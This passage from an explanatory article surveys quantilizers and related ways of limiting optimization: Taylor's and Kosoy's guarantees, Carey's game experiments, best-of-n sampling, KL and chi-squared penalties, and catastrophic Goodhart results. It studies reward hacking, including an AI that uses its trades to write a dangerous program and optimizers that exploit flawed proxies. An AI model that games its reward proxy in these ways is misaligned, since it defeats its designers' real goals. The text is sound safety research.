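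Taylor warns against relying on the assumption that costs add up across steps, with an example in which the harm comes from the combination of steps. A trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and γ makes both equally likely. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. The AI could use its trades to write the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under γ, so a designer who assumed that costs add up would conclude that the AI was at most twice as costly as random trading. Quantilizing each trade separately would not produce this program, but the additive assumption doesn't rule out an agent that does.

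Vanessa Kosoy extended the additive case in 2018 in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which the *Quantilization* index lists. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of repeated choice. It has a set of states, and the chance of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. In Kosoy's version, every state has a known reward and an unknown penalty, and the agent compares its behavior with that of a trusted reference policy. What matters is how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. In Taylor's notation, the guarantee is

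average g − k × the highest ratio of visits to any state.

This is the 2016 formula with visits to states in place of probabilities of actions. An agent now exceeds the bound only if it spends far more time in some state than the reference policy does, not just because it makes many choices. The agent can't visit states in any proportions it likes, so the solution usually isn't a simple "top fraction". Kosoy proves that with the usual form of discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the best policy can be based on the current state alone, though the agent may have to choose at random. An algorithm based on linear programming finds a policy as close to the best as desired, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The same index lists a sequel, *Computing an exact quantilal policy*.

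The agent must know the MDP in advance, and the penalties must still add up over time. A designer could handle the trading example by including the recorded file in the state, so that a penalty could apply to a file containing a dangerous program. But a million-bit file has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states would be useless.

### Tests in three games

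Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, treating the agent's behavior over a whole game as one action. In each game, the designer's real aim differed from the proxy.

| Game | Proxy | True objective | What the proxy maximizer did | Human runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
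| Video Pinball | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in those runs. The imitator learned from all the runs, and the maximizer was a reinforcement learning agent. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five random seeds each.

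The quantilizers achieved a better true result than the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is more favorable than the results.

The pattern doesn't match the theory well either. Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball meets the condition for Carey's quantilizer guarantee, because its hidden reward is never above zero. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer with access to γ, whereas these networks learned to copy a limited sample of runs and did so imperfectly. They had very little to learn from in the top 1%, which was about 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

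## Later methods for limiting optimization

Later in 2016, Taylor and three MIRI colleagues published a research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. One of its eight topics is "mild optimization", which aims for a system that pursues a goal without pushing it to its extreme. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, places quantilizers under limited optimization.

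Developers of language models mostly limit optimization in other ways, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point. The right restraint depends on the kind of error the designer expects in the proxy. For example, a cap on probability ratios is right if the designer assumes a bound on the average error.

### Best-of-n sampling

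In best-of-n sampling, a language model supplies γ and a reward model supplies g. The reward model is a network trained to score answers, usually on human judgments. The system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Jermyn effectively proposed this procedure for quantilizing a language model.

Best-of-n can choose an answer x only if x is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most nγ(x). The probability ratio therefore never exceeds n, the same bound as for a 1/n-quantilizer, but best-of-n has a lower proxy score on average. With n = 10, the chosen answer ranks on average 9.1% from the top of the model's answers, compared with 5% for a 0.1-quantilizer, because sometimes all ten draws are mediocre. For plans A to D with k = 2, best-of-2 has an expected score of 6.2 and a guarantee of 2.2, compared with 7 and 3 for the 0.5-quantilizer.

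In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how often the chosen answer was correct as n grew, drawing up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They also tested a remedy they call caution, in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and the system lowers an answer's score when that prediction is poor. The table gives the accuracy at the best n and then at n = 512.

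| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. Caution relies on the errors lying in answers that look unusual, but Taylor's adversary can hide them in ordinary-looking ones. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its scores did more harm than good there. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K questions, so the other two tests also show that the penalty works on unfamiliar material.

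Another remedy is to choose the n that gives the highest true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds this n using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. The algorithm relies on a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows.

They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose that only answers near the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy are good, and that the first group contributes 50 times as much to the average over γ. The expected true reward then peaks at n = 2, falls to a minimum at n = 9 and peaks again near n = 100. The theorem does hold in the more usual case where the true reward rises with the proxy up to some point and then falls.

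Khalaf and colleagues tested that case with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy match the true reward except in the proxy's top 5%, where a higher score meant a worse answer. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a tuned "soft" version, which picks among the n answers at random but favors high scores. From about n = 50, the soft version got about 10% more true reward.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed error

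Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty limits the average log ratio of new to original probabilities, but not the largest ratio. Moving 1% of the probability onto a one-in-a-million action adds only about 0.08 nats to the divergence, but makes that action 10,000 times likelier. In Taylor's setting, the worst-case loss would be 10,000k.

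Whether this matters depends on how large the rare errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, where the chance of an extreme value falls at least exponentially fast, from heavy-tailed errors, where it falls more slowly. They prove that if the proxy's scores under γ are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, an agent can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

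The proof works by moving a little probability onto extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising this to 1% adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. A cap of 100 on the ratio of new to original probability would rule out both changes, since the first multiplies the probability by ten million and the second by far more.

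If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error and the true objective f is light-tailed, the proxy score can go to infinity while expected f ends up no higher than under γ. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although failing to improve on γ is not necessarily a disaster. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

The problem also affects quantilizers. Another of the theorems concerns an agent that picks at random from γ among actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of f and has a sufficiently heavier tail than f, expected f falls back to its average under γ as the threshold rises and q approaches 0. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected f instead grows without limit, provided f has no upper bound. The cap therefore limits the damage from a given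 q, but it doesn't ensure that a smaller q brings any benefit.

Independence is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of f, yet selecting for high proxy scores still achieves nothing. In their example, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad actions and noisy only for middling ones, so the highest scores come from middling actions with large positive errors.

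They also examined two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. A search for high-scoring text found none that would raise the average reward much. Outputting the best result 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Other researchers have nevertheless seen true performance fall when they optimized against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality.

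Later theory compares the tail of the error with the tail of the true objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarize results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka for particular families of distributions. When the true objective has the heavier tail, optimization stays useful. As the error's tail grows heavier, optimization first becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases expected f falls without limit. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. HedgeTune avoids this problem only where a trusted judge can score a sample of answers that includes enough of the rare high scorers to show the decline.

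### Squared error and chi-squared penalties

Suppose that the designer can bound the average squared error instead of the average error:

E_γ[(g − f)²] ≤ ε².

The agent's expected cost is the average over γ of the probability ratio times c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, so

E_p[c] = E_γ[(p/γ) · c] ≤ ε · √(E_γ[(p/γ)²]) = ε · √(1 + χ²).

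χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is one less than the average squared ratio. The adversary can reach this limit by making each action's cost proportional to its ratio, so the agent's guarantee is E_p[g] − ε√(1 + χ²).

The best policy is similar in form to a quantilizer. The highest guarantee V now solves E_γ[max(g − V, 0)²] = ε², and the agent again drops every action that scores below V. But it picks the others in proportion to γ(x)(g(x) − V) instead of γ(x), so it favors the highest scores. With ε = 9.94, the four plans again give V = 3. The agent picks B 20% of the time, C 31.5% and D 48.5%, whereas the 0.5-quantilizer picks D only 2% of the time. The agent can pick D more often because a squared-error bound of this size lets g overrate D by at most 99.4, while a bound of 9.94 on the average error would allow 994.

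The same change of assumption makes best-of-n look safer. Its worst-case loss can grow in proportion to n under an average error bound, but is at most about ε√(n/2) under a squared-error bound. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct a case where best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least 0.17ε√n, so growth with the square root of n can occur. They propose sampling under a chi-squared penalty instead. Yu and colleagues report that this method stops performance from falling as n grows, but is too conservative and rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

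In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a chi-squared penalty from a different premise, that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound rises with the proxy reward and falls as √((1 − r²)χ²) grows. As in Kosoy's work, the divergence χ² compares how often the new policy and the base policy visit each state and action.

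They compared penalties in five environments. In the RLHF one, where a larger reward model stood in for the true objective, the original model scored 16.37 and training without a penalty brought this down to 9.16. A KL penalty gave 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. The gap was much wider in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin:

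| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on each action | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visits | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Small changes to each dose can add up to very different glucose levels, which a penalty on single actions misses. These results use the penalty strength that worked best for each method. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a designer who can't see the true reward can't choose the strength this way.

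Liu and colleagues set up the problem as Taylor did, with an adversary who picks the worst true reward that the premise allows. If g and f both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the exact guarantee is

r · E_p[g] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E_p[g]²).

The adversary cannot change the part of f that follows g, but it chooses the rest of f to work against the agent. Across the tested environments, policies trained on this objective had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw's method.

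The correlation premise is stronger than it may look. Under it, an agent making a single choice can always improve on γ by raising each action's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, which makes the penalty term zero. For the four plans, the largest such shift picks D 33% of the time and is guaranteed to help if r is positive. But if D were really worth −100 and the other scores were right, r would be −0.87. Assuming a positive correlation therefore rules out the case that makes D dangerous, and a designer who estimated r from a sample without D would find a perfect correlation.

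No selection method is the most cautious by every measure. When scores vary continuously, the four methods below all have the same average rank as best-of-10, which is the top 9.1%.

| Way of choosing | Highest ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18-quantilizer | 5.5 | 1.70 | 4.50 |
| Linear weighting of the top 27% | 7.3 | 1.49 | 3.89 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.403 | 4.26 |
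| Exponential weighting by rank | 11 | 1.398 | 4.50 |

The quantilizer has the smallest maximum ratio, linear weighting has the lowest chi-squared divergence, and exponential weighting has the lowest KL divergence. Best-of-10's KL divergence is close to the minimum, but its maximum ratio is nearly twice the quantilizer's.

### Dropping the top or aiming for a target

All of these rules favor higher scores. Jeremy Gillen's 2023 work on soft optimization shows that a different assumption about the error can justify excluding the highest-scoring actions. Suppose the designer knows how f tends to vary with g, and that expected f falls as g rises past some point. It then makes sense to rank actions by expected f and quantilize on that ranking. If D's expected f were −50, the agent would keep B and C and drop D.

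Taylor's agent never does this, because it can't tell from her premise where the errors are. Dropping D while keeping B and C would reduce the score without lowering the highest ratio. Cutting off the top therefore requires more knowledge than quantilizing does, and a designer who misplaces the cut may discard the best actions or keep the worst.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues avoid maximization altogether in their aspiration-based designs. The designer sets a target or a range for the expected value of some quantity, and the agent looks for a way to meet it. There are usually many ways, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them.

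The objection is that even mild pursuit of a bad goal can be harmful. A target limits the agent's proxy score but lets it reach that score in any way. Suppose the target for the four plans is an expected score of 19, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer's. An agent could meet it by choosing D 18% of the time and A the rest. That makes D 18 times as likely as under γ, and with k = 2 the guarantee is about −17, compared with −1 for the quantilizer. The target may also be so high that only harmful plans can reach it, in which case an agent that aims for it exactly will choose them.

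### Limiting capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general case for limiting optimization. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with a useless but harmless policy, chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true reward. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, which lies between the value of that policy and the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal.

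Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe to maximize. The minimum grows as outcomes become harder to attain. If even the most attainable outcome can be attained in only one environment in a million, the minimum is multiplied by a million, because the proxy has to rank safe alternatives for all the other environments. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes, or of different groups of similar outcomes, are independent, which makes the designer's task harder than if an agent could generalize from one group to another.

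A later theorem in the paper, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with a KL penalty for departing from the uninformed policies. However few bits the designer can communicate, optimizing some proxy to some degree does better than the uninformed baseline, provided that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others. The reason is similar to that for the correlation result. For a small amount of optimization, the gain is roughly that amount times the covariance between proxy and true value under the starting distribution, so any proxy with a positive covariance helps at first. The theorem doesn't specify how much optimization is too much, or guarantee that a given proxy will help.

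Marklund and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizer paper once, among works on limiting optimization power, without analyzing it. A KL penalty is enough for their result because they assume finitely many policies and outcomes and a true reward between −1 and 1. These assumptions rule out the unbounded errors that make a KL penalty fail in Kwa's theorem.

Best-of-n and KL penalties are also more practical because developers already know how to apply them to large models. A participant in the 2026 discussion of *Risk-averse AIs*, a piece by the research organization Forethought, remarked that how to train a quantilizer is still an open problem. One difficulty in Carey's experiments was that a small q left too few examples to copy.
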